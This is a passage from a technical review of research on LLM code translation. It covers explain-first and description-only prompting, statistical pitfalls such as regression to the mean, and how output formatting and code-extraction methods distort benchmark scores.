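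GPT-3.5's longer explanations worked no better than its short ones, but they also had different content, so comparing them does not show which part of an explanation changes the translation. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) makes the general point that asking for longer reasoning changes more than its length. A clean test for code translation would add filler of the same length as the explanation, which Tang and colleagues did not do.

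### Hard programs and easy ones

Tang and colleagues found that explanations tended to help with hard programs and could hurt with easy ones. They measured a program's difficulty by its pass@1 under the direct prompt, then counted how often the explain-first prompt scored higher or lower than that same pass@1.

This method would produce part of the pattern even if explanations did nothing. Scores can't fall for programs that failed all 20 direct attempts or rise for programs that succeeded in all 20. Regression to the mean has the same effect on programs in between, because those with unusually low scores were, on average, unlucky and tend to score higher when measured again.

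For example, if 100 programs each have a 50% chance of passing under either prompt, then in 20 attempts per program with the first prompt, about 13 programs will pass seven times or fewer, with an average score of about 32%. An evaluator would label these programs hard. With the second prompt, their average would return to 50%, an apparent gain of 18 points even though the two prompts are equally effective.

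The real effect of chance is probably smaller, because GPT-3.5 ran at a low temperature and its 20 attempts at a program would often have been alike. But the problem would remain even if every attempt were identical, because the model fails on some programs with one prompt that it happens to translate correctly with another. This means a reworded direct prompt could also seem to help with "hard" programs, so it would be a good control.

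Songqiang Chen and colleagues found that splitting ten attempts between two prompts solved more hard problems than using either prompt for all ten. The direct prompt alone solved 62.0%, and the prompt with pseudocode and the source program solved 63.7%. Five attempts with each solved 70.5%.

Tang and colleagues did not correct for regression to the mean. They tested a rule that uses the explanation only for programs that scored below 90% with the direct prompt, and it beat both prompts in nearly every translation direction. The average advantage over the better prompt was about 1.8 points, and the largest was 6.2, from Racket to Julia. They describe the rule as impractical because it requires running the direct prompt first. They also used the same direct attempts to choose the prompt and to calculate the final score, so any program that reached 90% by luck kept its lucky score. Sorting the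 programs with ten of the attempts and scoring them with the other ten would have removed this bias.

Songqiang Chen and colleagues used problems from the website LeetCode, whose difficulty labels are a better measure of difficulty because they don't depend on the experiment. Translating from both pseudocode and the source program raised average pass@10 by 0.6 points on easy problems, 0.7 on medium ones and 1.7 on hard ones. The gain is still largest on hard problems, but it is small, and easy problems do not get worse on average. Hard problems also have more failures to fix, and the pseudocode removed a smaller share of them, about 5% compared with about 7% on easy problems.

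### Picking the best of 20 explanations

If the content of an explanation matters, some explanations should be better than others. Tang and colleagues generated 20 short explanations for each program and one translation from each explanation. In Python-to-Racket translation, a randomly chosen explanation led to a correct translation 41.1% of the time. Choosing the best of the 20 for each program raised the rate to 70.2%. They see this gap as significant room for improvement.

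The 70.2% success rate from choosing the "best" explanation is probably mostly luck. Each explanation was used for only one translation, so the "best" explanation is any whose translation passed, and 70.2% is the share of programs with at least one success in 20 attempts. A program that passes 5% of the time, whatever the explanation, has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

Another result in the paper gives a rough estimate of how much is luck. When GPT-3.5 made several attempts from a single explanation, its pass@10 for Racket was 58.3%, so repeated attempts alone account for about 17 of the 29 points. Twenty attempts from one explanation would account for more, so varying the explanation adds at most 12 points, and some of that may come from more varied translations rather than better explanations.

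The researchers also tried to find good explanations without running the translations. Their most successful method used CodeGen2 to score how well the explanation predicted the code and the code predicted the explanation. In Racket, the chosen explanations scored 43.5% on the original translations but 40.7% on 20 new translations from each, slightly below a random choice. In Java, they still beat a random choice, scoring 85.4% compared with 83.0%. Across all 18 target languages, with four examples in the prompt, the chosen explanations beat unselected ones by an average of 0.7 points.

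For some programs, the explanation may still make a real difference. In one of the paper's examples, all 20 new translations from the chosen explanation passed, although translations from three other explanations of the same program had failed. In another, all 20 new translations from the chosen explanation failed, although two explanations with very similar wording had each produced a correct translation. Tang and colleagues could not tell the good explanations from the bad ones by reading them.

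## Keeping the source program in view or replacing it with a description

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 still had the source program in its prompt when it translated, so it could use the code if its explanation was poor, which is impossible in description-only translation. Researchers often use one name, such as "translation through natural language", for both procedures, which is the main reason their conclusions seem to conflict. Most studies that add a description to the source report gains, usually small ones, while most that replace the source with a description report losses, some of them large.

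### Two steps and two chances to fail

Description-only translation works only if the model describes the program adequately and then writes correct code from the description. Suppose that 85% of descriptions are adequate and that the model writes a correct program from 85% of those. If an inadequate description always leads to a wrong program, the success rate is

0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225

or about 72%. If the same model translates 80% of programs correctly with a direct prompt, it does worse by going through a description, even though it is more than 80% reliable at each step. To reach 80%, it would have to succeed about 89% of the time at both.

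When the source stays in view, the model can still translate the program correctly after writing an inadequate description, because it can read the code. If it does so in half of those cases, the success rate rises to 0.7225 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 80%.

Description-only translation could still do better than direct translation in some cases, since writing code from a clear description may be easier than translating a tangled program. For example, 72% would be an improvement if the direct prompt succeeded only 65% of the time. The loss should also shrink as models get better at both steps.

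In *Specification-Driven Code Translation Powered by Large Language Models*, Saha, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) checked 250 model-written descriptions by hand and found 218 (87.2%) correct. The other 32 all led to wrong translations when the model saw only the description. When it also saw the source program, 15 of the 32 translations were correct.

They also report that 81.0% of correct descriptions led to correct translations, but they calculate this from 232 correct descriptions instead of 218. This discrepancy doesn't affect the number of correct translations, which was 188 when the model had only the descriptions and 210 when it also had the source. Programs with a wrong description account for 15 of the 22 additional correct translations.

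One of the wrong descriptions came from the Python line `a, b, c = b, c, a + b + c`, which updates three variables at once using their old values. The model described it as a sequence of steps:

```
SET temp TO a
SET a TO b
SET b TO c
SET c TO temp + b + c
```

By the last step, `b` has already changed. Starting from 1, 2 and 3, the Python line gives 2, 3 and 6, but the description gives 2, 3 and 7. The model then translated the description into Java, including the mistake. When it worked from the source alone, it got the program right.

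### Both designs on the same programs

*NL in the Middle* (Tai, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared ten prompts on a single model, Open GPT4 8X7B. This is an open model, not OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 82.0% on the same programs in earlier work. The model translated 1,000 CodeNet programs in C, C++, Go, Java and Python into each of the other four languages, for a total of 4,000 translations per prompt. Besides descriptions, the study tested abstract syntax trees, which represent a program's structure as nested elements.

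| What the model writes before translating | Source in view | Examples in prompt | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct) | Yes | 0 | 28.6 |
| Nothing (direct) | Yes | 1 | 33.5 |
| Description | No | 0 | 10.7 |
| Syntax tree | No | 0 | 2.6 |
| Description, then tree | No | 0 | 9.0 |
| Tree, then description | No | 0 | 11.2 |
| Description | Yes | 1 | 42.4 |
| Syntax tree | Yes | 1 | 32.2 |
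| Description, then tree | Yes | 1 | 39.6 |
| Tree, then description | Yes | 1 | 37.9 |

Tai and colleagues report that explaining first increased successful translations by "13.8%". The success rate rose from 28.6% to 42.4%, which is a gain of 13.8 percentage points, or 48% in relative terms. But only the explain-first prompt contains a worked example. Adding the same example to the direct prompt raises its score to 33.5%, so the example accounts for 4.9 points of the gain and explaining for the other 8.9.

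Even the 8.9 points may come partly from the example. In the explain-first prompt, the example also includes a description from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to programming tasks in many languages, so the model has a good description to follow when it writes its own. On the AVATAR programs, explaining first raised the score from 17.6% to 24.3%, but the researchers did not test the direct prompt with an example there, so the effect of explaining cannot be separated from the effect of the example.

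The description-only prompts had no examples, so the right comparison is the direct prompt without an example. Replacing the source with a description lowered the score from 28.6% to 10.7%. Comparing 10.7% with the 42.4% for explaining first would exaggerate the effect of removing the source, because the explain-first prompt also included an example.

Having the model write something before the translation does not by itself improve the score. When the model could see the source, writing a syntax tree first did slightly worse than the example alone, and adding a tree to the description lowered the score. Tai and colleagues conclude that the description should come before the tree. Their results support this when the model can see the source, but putting the tree first works better when it cannot.

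Saha and colleagues made a similar comparison on three models, using pseudocode as the description. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder each produced 6,080 translations per prompt, and Magicoder, a smaller open model, produced 1,050. When a translation failed, the model received the compiler's error message, or the failing input with its expected output, and had up to three attempts to repair the program. The final scores therefore measure translation and debugging together. Subtracting the gains reported for repair gives approximate first-attempt scores.

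| Model | Source only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before repair | 75.4 | 59.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4, after repair | 81.6 | 74.9 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, before repair | 89.6 | 80.7 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, after repair | 97.1 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| Magicoder, after repair | 58.8 | 35.0 | 59.1 |

With a description added to the source, GPT-4 scored 1.6 points higher after repair than with the source alone, but 2.9 points lower before repair. The source-only result comes from an earlier study by Pan and colleagues, so a different model version or repair procedure could account for part of any difference.

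The DeepSeek-Coder comparison is cleaner because Saha and colleagues ran all three conditions themselves. Before repair, adding a description made no difference on average, and replacing the source with a description lowered the score by about nine points. Repair closed most of that gap. An evaluation that reported only the scores after repair would make description-only translation look almost harmless for this model.

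The averages also hide differences between source languages. After repair, adding the description to the source improved GPT-4's translations of Python and C++ programs but worsened those of C and Go programs. Before repair, only the Python programs benefited. On CodeNet, their score rose from 79.0% to 81.7%, while the score for Go programs fell from 84.5% to 77.4%. Saha and colleagues suggest that Python code often packs a lot of logic into a few lines, which a description can spell out. Descriptions of programs in lower-level languages tend to drop details that the translation needs.

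### What descriptions leave out

Kowalczuk and colleagues compared four prompts to choose one for their main experiment. Three were direct prompts: a minimal request, a longer one that assigns the model a role, and a version of the longer one that also asks for a marked code block. They call the last of these "1-shot", but it is a zero-shot prompt with formatting instructions, because its example is a code block containing only a placeholder comment rather than a solved translation.

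The fourth prompt was description-only. In the published prompt templates, the second request contains the description and the name of the target language, but not the source program.

| Prompt | Dolphin-Mistral | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal direct | 17.2 | 7.0 |
| Longer direct | 21.7 | 7.6 |
| Longer direct, with code block | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| Description-only | 12.7 | 4.8 |

Description-only translation reached about 56% of the best prompt's accuracy on both models. The longer direct prompt without the code block is a fairer comparison, since the second description-only request uses nearly the same wording. Description-only translation reached 58% of that prompt's accuracy on Dolphin-Mistral and 64% on Mistral.

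Description-only translation also changed the types of error. Without the source to imitate, the models made fewer compilation errors than with the best prompt. The rate fell from 46.1% to 41.9% for Dolphin-Mistral and from 69.1% to 57.8% for Mistral. Programs that ran but gave wrong outputs rose from 15.1% to 25.5% for Dolphin-Mistral and from 9.1% to 18.8% for Mistral. Some of this increase is expected, because more programs compiled and only those can give wrong outputs. But the number of correct programs also fell, so the descriptions must have lost part of what the programs did.

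The request for the description may be partly to blame, because it asks the model to describe the code but doesn't ask for enough detail to rebuild it. CodeNet and AVATAR programs read input in a fixed layout and print an exact output, so a description that omits the layout will probably lead to a failed translation. Kowalczuk and colleagues also stopped testing this prompt after two weak models and never tried it on Codestral, the strongest model in their study.

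Saha and colleagues found that GPT-4's pass rate varied with the type of description it was given. It translated 164 Python programs into Java from three kinds of description. The pass rate was 77.4% with pseudocode, which had lines such as "for each element x in array", 73.2% with a description of the order of steps and decisions, and 67.7% with a more abstract summary of the inputs, outputs and algorithm. With the abstract summary, 16 fewer programs passed than with pseudocode, and 13.4% of translations had compilation errors, compared with 3.7% for pseudocode. Saha and colleagues chose pseudocode for their main experiment because of this test, so their description-only scores are probably higher than ordinary prose would give.

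Even detailed pseudocode loses information. Songqiang Chen and colleagues examined 100 translations that succeeded with a direct prompt but failed when the model used pseudocode. The pseudocode was wrong in 66% of them, incomplete in 27% and ambiguous in 17%, with some in more than one category. In one ambiguous case, a Rust loop stopped one short of a list's length. The pseudocode described the loop as going "from 0 to length of nums", and the model wrote a Go loop that ran one step too far.

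Errors of this kind occurred even with the source in view, possibly partly because the model was instructed to treat the pseudocode as its main guide and to consult the source only for missing details. With a prompt that gave the source priority, the model might have translated more of these programs correctly.

The table gives the study's pass@10 over problems of every difficulty. In the mixed condition, five of the ten attempts used the direct prompt and five used pseudocode with the source.

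| Model | Direct | Pseudocode only | Pseudocode and source | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.8 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 74.1 | 85.9 | 90.9 |
| Phi-4 | 83.6 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79.7 | 61.9 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 79.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| Mean | 83.2 | 75.2 | 84.0 | 88.8 |

Replacing the source with pseudocode lowered the larger Qwen model's score by less than one point and the smaller one's by almost 18. This fits the two-step argument, since a stronger model fails less often at both steps.

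Most of the loss seems to come from writing the description. When the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the pseudocode, the smaller Qwen model's description-only score on medium problems rose from 59.3% to 80.4%, slightly above its direct score of 79.3%. With DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode, the average description-only score across the five models was also slightly higher than the direct score at every difficulty level.

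### Adding a description to the source

Keeping the source in view removes most of the loss, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. In Songqiang Chen and colleagues' study, pseudocode with the source beat the direct prompt by 0.8 points, and DeepSeek-Coder gained nothing before repair. The 8.9-point gain that Tai and colleagues reported is unusual. Their model was weak, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that explanations help most where the direct prompt does badly. However, the prompt Tai and colleagues used sharply lowered another weak model's score.

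*Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code* (Ramadan, Borchani and colleagues, 2026) also found small gains when it tested models on 49 APL functions from production software. APL is a compact language that uses special symbols to operate on whole arrays, and reproducing a single line can take a long C# function. One model call wrote a description, and a second received the description together with the APL source. All the prompts in the table also contained a method signature, the line that gives the C# function's argument and return types.

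| Model | Direct | With its own description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 28 of 49 | 29 of 49 |
| GPT-5 | 25 of 49 | 27 of 49 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 23 of 49 | 26 of 49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 49 | 18 of 49 |

All four models improved with descriptions, and Ramadan and colleagues call the improvement consistent. But each model gained only one to three programs, which could easily be chance for any one of them. The two open models were also trained separately for each condition, so their gains may come partly from the training.

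The method signature made a much bigger difference. Adding it to the direct prompt raised GPT-5's score from 10 programs to 25 and Claude Opus 4's from 20 to 28. APL code doesn't state the types that C# requires, so the signature gives the model information it would otherwise have to guess. A description that a model writes from the source can make the information in the source easier to see, but it can't add what is missing.

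A poor description may also hurt translation when the source is present. GPT-5 translated 25 programs correctly with the direct prompt, 27 with its own descriptions and 21 with descriptions by Qwen3-32B. The drop from 25 to 21 is too small to be conclusive, but Saha and colleagues found the same problem. Even with the source in view, their model failed on 17 of the 32 programs that had a wrong description.

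### Mixing direct and description-based attempts

The largest gain in Songqiang Chen and colleagues' study came from splitting the ten attempts between direct prompts and pseudocode prompts. Pseudocode without the source solved only 75.2% of problems by itself, but replacing half of the direct attempts with it raised the total from 83.2% to 88.5%. When the pseudocode prompts also included the source, the mix improved results by 4.1%, 7.4% and 13.8% in relative terms on easy, medium and hard problems, or about 3.8, 6.2 and 8.5 percentage points.

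Mixing works because the two prompts tend to fail on different programs. For example, one Python program used `bit_count`, a built-in function that counts the ones in a binary number. Go has no such function for ordinary integers. With the direct prompt, Phi-4 wrote bit operations that calculated something else. With the pseudocode prompt, it first described the function's purpose, then used that description to write a correct counting loop. In 56 of 100 examined cases where pseudocode succeeded and the direct prompt failed, the pseudocode had kept the model from copying a feature that does not work the same way in the target language.

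Part of the gain may come from variety, since any second prompt would have produced some different programs. The study partly tests this explanation, because the researchers also mixed direct attempts with translations that went through a third programming language. For the larger Qwen model, mixing in pseudocode did better in 109 of 120 comparisons, so the choice of second prompt matters. They did not test a reworded direct prompt.

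Saha and colleagues also recommend combining prompts, but their evidence is weaker. They count a program as solved if the source, the description or both together led to a correct translation, and compare that total with the number solved from the source alone. This gives the combination three attempts and the source only one, so the combination can never do worse. Songqiang Chen and colleagues, by contrast, kept the number of attempts at ten.

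Saha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-Coder's results program by program across 28 language pairs. With both the source and the description, the model solved 105 programs that it had missed with the source alone, but failed on 115 that it had solved with the source alone. With only the description, it gained 101 and lost 216. The model ran once per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, so repeating the same prompt would also have gained and lost some programs. Without that repeat, it is unclear how many of the 105 gains came from the description.

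Mixing helps only if the user can pick out the correct attempt. In translation this is often possible, because the original program can supply the expected output for any input. A user who takes the first translation without testing it doesn't benefit from mixing.

### Checking the description before using it

If most failures start with a bad description, one remedy is to correct the description before writing any code. *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (Grynets, Piznak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does this. The system first extracts facts such as names, conditions and data dependencies from the source. A model then writes a description in neutral language, and a checking step compares it with the source. If something is missing or wrong, the system changes only the faulty passages, because rewriting the whole text could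 introduce new errors. A person can settle ambiguities the model can't.

The model then writes the new program from the checked description instead of the source. Grynets and colleagues chose this design to stop the model from carrying the habits of one language into another, such as writing C++ that imitates Python. They report that natural language worked better than the other intermediate forms they tested, which included pseudocode and graphs of the program's structure.

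Grynets and colleagues cite Tai and colleagues' study as a direct motivation, but the gain in that study came from prompts that kept the source in view. The design Grynets and colleagues adopted is closer to the study's description-only prompt, which scored 10.7%, compared with 28.6% for the direct prompt. The study therefore doesn't support the new system, though it doesn't rule it out either, because Tai and colleagues did not check their descriptions.

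If checking the descriptions raised the share that were adequate from 85% to 95%, and the model still wrote correct code from 85% of the adequate ones, the success rate in the two-step calculation would rise from 72% to about 81%. Even if every description were adequate, the rate would reach only 85%, because the model would still make mistakes in the second step.

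## How output format and code extraction change the score

A correct translation can fail its tests because the evaluator compiled something other than the program the model wrote. Changing the prompt changes how a model formats its answer, so part of the difference in results between two prompts may come from the scoring.

### How a correct translation fails

Suppose a model translates the C++ averaging function into Java and produces this output:

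````
Here is the equivalent Java code:

```java
public class Average {
    public static int computeAverage(int a, int b) {
        return (a + b) / 2;
    }
}
```

This method adds the two numbers and halves the result.
````

The translation is correct. The lines with three back-ticks are Markdown code fences, which mark the start and end of a code block. If the evaluator saves the whole output as `Main.java`, the file won't compile, because a Java file can't begin with an English sentence and the back-tick is not a legal character in Java code.

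The code can still fail after the text and the fences are removed. The class name `Average` does not match `Main.java`, so the file won't compile. If the benchmark expected only a function and its tests call `compute_average`, the program fails even with the right file name, because the model wrote a complete class with a method named `computeAverage`.

An extraction failure occurs when the evaluator does not turn the model's output into a program that the tests can run. In a translation failure, the evaluator recovers the program, but the program is wrong. An output that fails extraction may also contain a faulty translation, but the tests cannot show whether it does.

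Compilation errors can come from the output format or from mistakes in the translated code. In Pan and colleagues' earlier study, 77.8% of unsuccessful translations failed to compile, and Macedo and colleagues argue that such errors often come from the output format. But many are real mistakes. For example, a Go program with an unused import does not compile, and Kowalczuk and colleagues found many such errors in Codestral's Go programs.

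### Eleven models under three prompts

Macedo and colleagues ran their 3,820 translation tasks on 11 open models released between August and December 2023. They first examined a sample of 440 outputs for each of two direct prompts. Some outputs were bare code, some had code inside fences, and some had a closing fence but no opening one. Any of these could also include explanations or notes. Only bare code with no added text can go straight to a compiler.

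In Pan and colleagues' study, 40.5% of outputs needed some processing when the model was given a minimal prompt ending with a label such as "Java Code:". The share was 73.6% with a longer prompt that assigned the model a role and told it to respond with code only. The paper's abstract gives a range of 26.4% to 73.7%, but according to the results section, 26.4% is the share of the longer prompt's outputs that needed no processing.

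The longer prompt tells the model to write only code, but 59.3% of its outputs contained extra text, compared with 32.7% for the minimal prompt, which has no such instruction. This may be because the minimal prompt looks like an unfinished document, which the model continues with code, while the longer prompt follows the chat format that each model's developers recommend, and chat models tend to explain their answers.

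The researchers then scored all the tasks in three ways. First, they compiled the outputs of the longer prompt directly. Second, they scored the same outputs after using a regular expression to extract the text between the first pair of code fences. Finally, they applied the same extraction to the outputs of a third prompt, which also asked for fenced code and supplied the opening fence. The table shows computational accuracy, in percent, for six of the models and the mean of all 11.

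| Model | Longer prompt, no extraction | Longer prompt, extraction | Format prompt, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 18.3 | 1.8 | 33.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.5 | 0.0 | 38.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5.2 | 13.2 | 34.1 |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0.0 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| WizardCoder Python 34B | 0.0 | 15.4 | 43.9 |
| Mean of 11 | 4.9 | 21.0 | 31.9 |

Format instructions and extraction together raised the mean to more than six times its original level. The first 16 points came entirely from the change in scoring, because the outputs stayed the same. The other 11 points came with a new prompt, so better translations could in principle account for some of them.

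Extraction lowered some models' scores and raised others'. The two smaller CodeLlama models mostly wrote code without fences, so the pattern rarely matched and their scores fell almost to zero. Magicoder-S-CL nearly always added fences, so it scored zero without extraction and about 43% with it.

The leading model also changes with each of the three scoring methods. CodeLlama 13B leads without extraction, Magicoder-S-CL leads when the extraction pattern is applied to the same outputs, and WizardCoder Python 34B leads with the format prompt. A reader who saw only the scores without extraction would think WizardCoder Python 34B could not translate at all. Macedo and colleagues checked 350 of its outputs by hand and found every one had extra text or an unexpected format.

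Mixtral scored zero with the format prompt for a different reason. The prompt had already opened a code block, but Mixtral often opened another. The pattern then captured the introductory remark between the two fences instead of the program. It found a match in 60.4% of Mixtral's outputs, but none of the matches compiled, so an evaluator who counts matches will miss the problem. In a hand-checked sample across all 11 models, the pattern matched 95.5% of outputs but recovered code from only 92.7%, and Mixtral accounted for the whole difference.

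These small open models are now old, but the problem is not limited to them. *Output Format Biases in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the same researchers' 2025 extension of the study, tests five closed models and finds that their output formats vary too. It also shows that format affects BLEU and CodeBLEU.

### Four extraction methods on the same outputs

Kowalczuk and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying four extraction methods to the outputs of a single prompt. All four methods processed the same text, so randomness in the models' output can't explain differences between the methods.

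The simplest method deletes the code fences and keeps everything else. A second method also deletes lines that begin with phrases typical of explanations. A strict method treats the output as a continuation of the code block opened at the end of the prompt and keeps only the code before the closing fence.

The researchers' own method, Flexible Extraction, repairs missing fences and scores each line. A line gains points for features such as a final semicolon, brackets, operators and programming keywords. It loses 5 points for starting with a bullet and 20 for starting like an explanation. In the Java example above, `return (a + b) / 2;` would score well above zero, and "Here is the equivalent Java code:" would score far below it.

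| Model | Delete fences | Delete fences and phrases | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.7 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 56.3 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.4 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| Mixtral | 15.6 | 21.5 | 5.4 | 23.1 |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Phi-3 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Mistral | 4.1 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| Dolphin-Phi-2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

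Codestral's accuracy ranges from 23.7% to 56.3% depending on the extraction method. More than half of its correct translations came with explanatory text, which the simplest method leaves in the file. Llama 3 scores 17.9% with Flexible Extraction and zero with the strict method, because it tends to put a remark before the code. Mixtral had the same problem in the earlier study.

The order of the models also changes. Dolphin-Mixtral narrowly beats Codestral when the evaluator only deletes fences, but Codestral scores twice as high with any other method. Dolphin-Mistral leads Mixtral by about 16 points with the strict method and trails it by 0.4 points with Flexible Extraction. Even Dolphin-Phi-2, the weakest model in the study, beats Llama 3 with the strict method.

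Flexible Extraction raises the average across the eight models by 7.3 points compared with deleting fences, a relative gain of about 53%. The gain varies widely by model. Codestral alone accounts for more than half of the increase, while Dolphin-Mistral and Phi-3 gain only about one point each.

The highest score is probably the most accurate here, because a program has to compile and pass its tests to count, and deleting the text around a wrong program is very unlikely to make it right. Changes to the code itself need more care. Kowalczuk and colleagues renamed Java classes, which seems fair because their prompt never told the model the file name. Adding missing imports as well would be correcting the translation.

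### Why the scoring can favour one prompt

An explain-first prompt is more prone to extraction failures than a direct prompt because it asks for prose. If the model explains and translates in the same reply, the evaluator has to find where the program begins. The explanation may also quote lines of the source program in a fenced block, and an extractor that takes the first fenced block would then send those lines to the compiler instead of the translation.

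Suppose that a model translates 60% of programs correctly with a direct prompt and 65% when it explains them first. If extraction fails on 5% of the direct outputs and 20% of the explain-first outputs, regardless of whether the translations are correct, the measured scores are

0.60 × 0.95 = 57%

0.65 × 0.80 = 52%

A real gain of five points would look like a loss of five points.

Tang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because the output they scored began inside the target function. Their stop sequences could still cut off code, which may have happened in PHP when the explanation was blank.

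A limit on output length can also penalise explanations. Macedo and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 new tokens, which is enough for most direct translations. But for a 500-token program, an explanation as detailed as the longest in Tang and colleagues' study would take about 2,500 tokens, so the model would reach the limit before it started translating.

The bias can also favour prompts that show the expected format. When Macedo and colleagues extracted code with a fixed pattern, adding a request for fenced code lowered Mixtral's score from 35.6% to zero. When Kowalczuk and colleagues made nearly the same change but used Flexible Extraction, Mixtral's score rose from 22.2% to 23.0%. The two studies used different programs, so the score levels are not comparable, but the difference in how the scores changed probably reflects the extraction method more than the quality of the translations.

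Format instructions might also affect how well a model solves the task. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks. Simple comparisons suggested that a required format sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, but a causal analysis found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. The tasks did not involve code translation, so this is only indirect evidence that most of the gain from a format prompt comes from extraction.

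### Separating extraction failures from wrong translations

An evaluator can split a score into two parts:

score = share of outputs with extractable code × accuracy among those outputs

We can do this calculation roughly from Macedo and colleagues' results, using the share of outputs that matched their pattern. For CodeLlama 34B, the format prompt raised the match rate from 40.2% to 98.1%, while accuracy among the matched outputs rose only from 32.8% to 34.7%. If that accuracy had stayed at 32.8%, the model's score would still have risen from 13.2% to about 32%, so extraction accounts for about 19 of the 21 points it gained.

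For six of the ten models other than Mixtral, accuracy among matched outputs was lower with the format prompt. WizardCoder Python 34B's accuracy fell from 54% to 44%. The format prompt may not have made its translations worse, since only 28.5% of its outputs matched with the longer prompt, and these may have been easier programs. But these results give little reason to think that the format prompt improved the translations.

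Long, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, make a similar distinction for language models in general, measuring performance when the model follows the required format separately from performance regardless of format. Both measures can be useful. A company that feeds a model's output straight into a compiler can reasonably count a stray sentence as a failure, but a researcher testing whether explaining a program improves its translation should not count it as one.

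The most useful precaution is to save each raw output before any processing. The evaluator can then score the same outputs with several extraction methods, without calling the model again or adding noise from new translations. If explain-first prompting scores lower than direct prompting under strict extraction but equally well under tolerant extraction, the gap came from scoring. If the gap stays about the same under every reasonable method, extraction is less likely to explain it.

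For each output, the evaluator should record whether the extraction method found any code, whether the code compiled, and whether it passed the tests. A person should also read a random sample of the failures from each prompt, because the method can extract the wrong text without reporting an error. If a score is close to zero, the evaluator should read some of the outputs before treating it as a measure of ability.

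A more lenient scoring rule counts a translation as correct if any extraction method produces a passing program. This works well when the output contains one program. But if the model writes two versions and different methods extract different ones, the model gets two attempts, and its score is no longer comparable with pass@1.

Rescoring cannot recover code that the model never wrote or that the evaluation cut off, so the evaluator should also record whether each output ended because the model finished on its own, hit a stop sequence or reached the token limit. Outputs that reached the token limit need to be rerun with a higher one.

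Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest avoiding much of the extraction problem by restricting the tokens a model can choose, so that it can write only code or a fixed data format. They have not tested this, and note that the restriction might change translation quality. It would also prevent the model from explaining the program in ordinary prose in the same reply, so an explain-first prompt would need a separate, unrestricted step for the explanation.

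## Tests on stronger and reasoning models

GPT-3.5 and the small open models in most of the earlier experiments start writing the translation immediately unless prompted to do something else first. Many newer models are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, even without being told to. If writing an explanation helps by making the model work out what the program does, a reasoning model may already get that benefit from a direct prompt.

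### What a reasoning model does with a direct prompt

DeepSeek-R1 prints its reasoning before it translates, so researchers can read it. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave R1 and a smaller model derived from it 376 translation tasks with the benchmark's standard prompt. Two other models then divided each reasoning text into steps and labelled each step with one of eight actions. Across the four kinds of coding task in the study, more than 95% of the texts included a step that clarified the problem. The characteristic order in translation was to understand the task, design a solution, plan the implementation and then write code. R1 followed this order in 36.5% of translation tasks, compared with 9.5% of the other tasks.

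OpenAI hides o1-mini's reasoning but reports how many tokens the reasoning uses. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked the model to translate short Java functions into Python with a direct prompt. On average, it wrote 402 hidden tokens and 122 visible ones.

A reasoning model given a "direct" prompt still writes about the source program at length in its hidden reasoning before translating it, much like following an explain-first prompt. An explain-first prompt therefore adds a second explanation to the hidden one. If the score stays the same, explanations may still be useful, because the model may have produced one in both conditions.

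Asking o1-mini to summarise a program before translating it increased its hidden reasoning rather than replacing it. In tests by Guoqing Wang and colleagues, the model's hidden tokens rose from 402 to 669 when translating Java to Python, and from 478 to 708 when translating Python to Java.

### The first re-test: GPT-4o and o1-mini

Guoqing Wang and colleagues tested whether prompting methods developed for models like GPT-3.5 still helped newer ones. They used GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, and o1-mini, which does, on a cleaned version of the TransCoder set with 568 functions. They ran each method three times and averaged the results.

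The paper's summarise-first method has the model summarise the source program and then produce the translation. The paper calls this a kind of chain-of-thought prompting but does not make clear whether the model still sees the source program during the second step, so the method could be either explain-first prompting or description-only translation. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Prompt | Java to Python, GPT-4o | Java to Python, o1-mini | Python to Java, GPT-4o | Python to Java, o1-mini |
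|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94.7 | 94.3 | 0 | 8.5 |
| One example | 94.4 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
| Summarise-first | 94.1 | 94.3 | 66.0 | 9.9 |

All six Java-to-Python scores lie between 94.1% and 95.4%. GPT-4o's best and worst prompts differ by 0.6 points, or about three functions. Neither the prompt nor the hidden reasoning makes a noticeable difference.

GPT-4o's score on Python-to-Java translation rises from zero to 77.6% when the prompt includes one example. The model could clearly translate these functions already, and the main problem was the format. The benchmark expects a single function, but Java methods have to sit inside a class, so the models often wrote a complete class. The example showed them the expected form. Java-to-Python translation had no such problem, probably because Python functions can stand alone.

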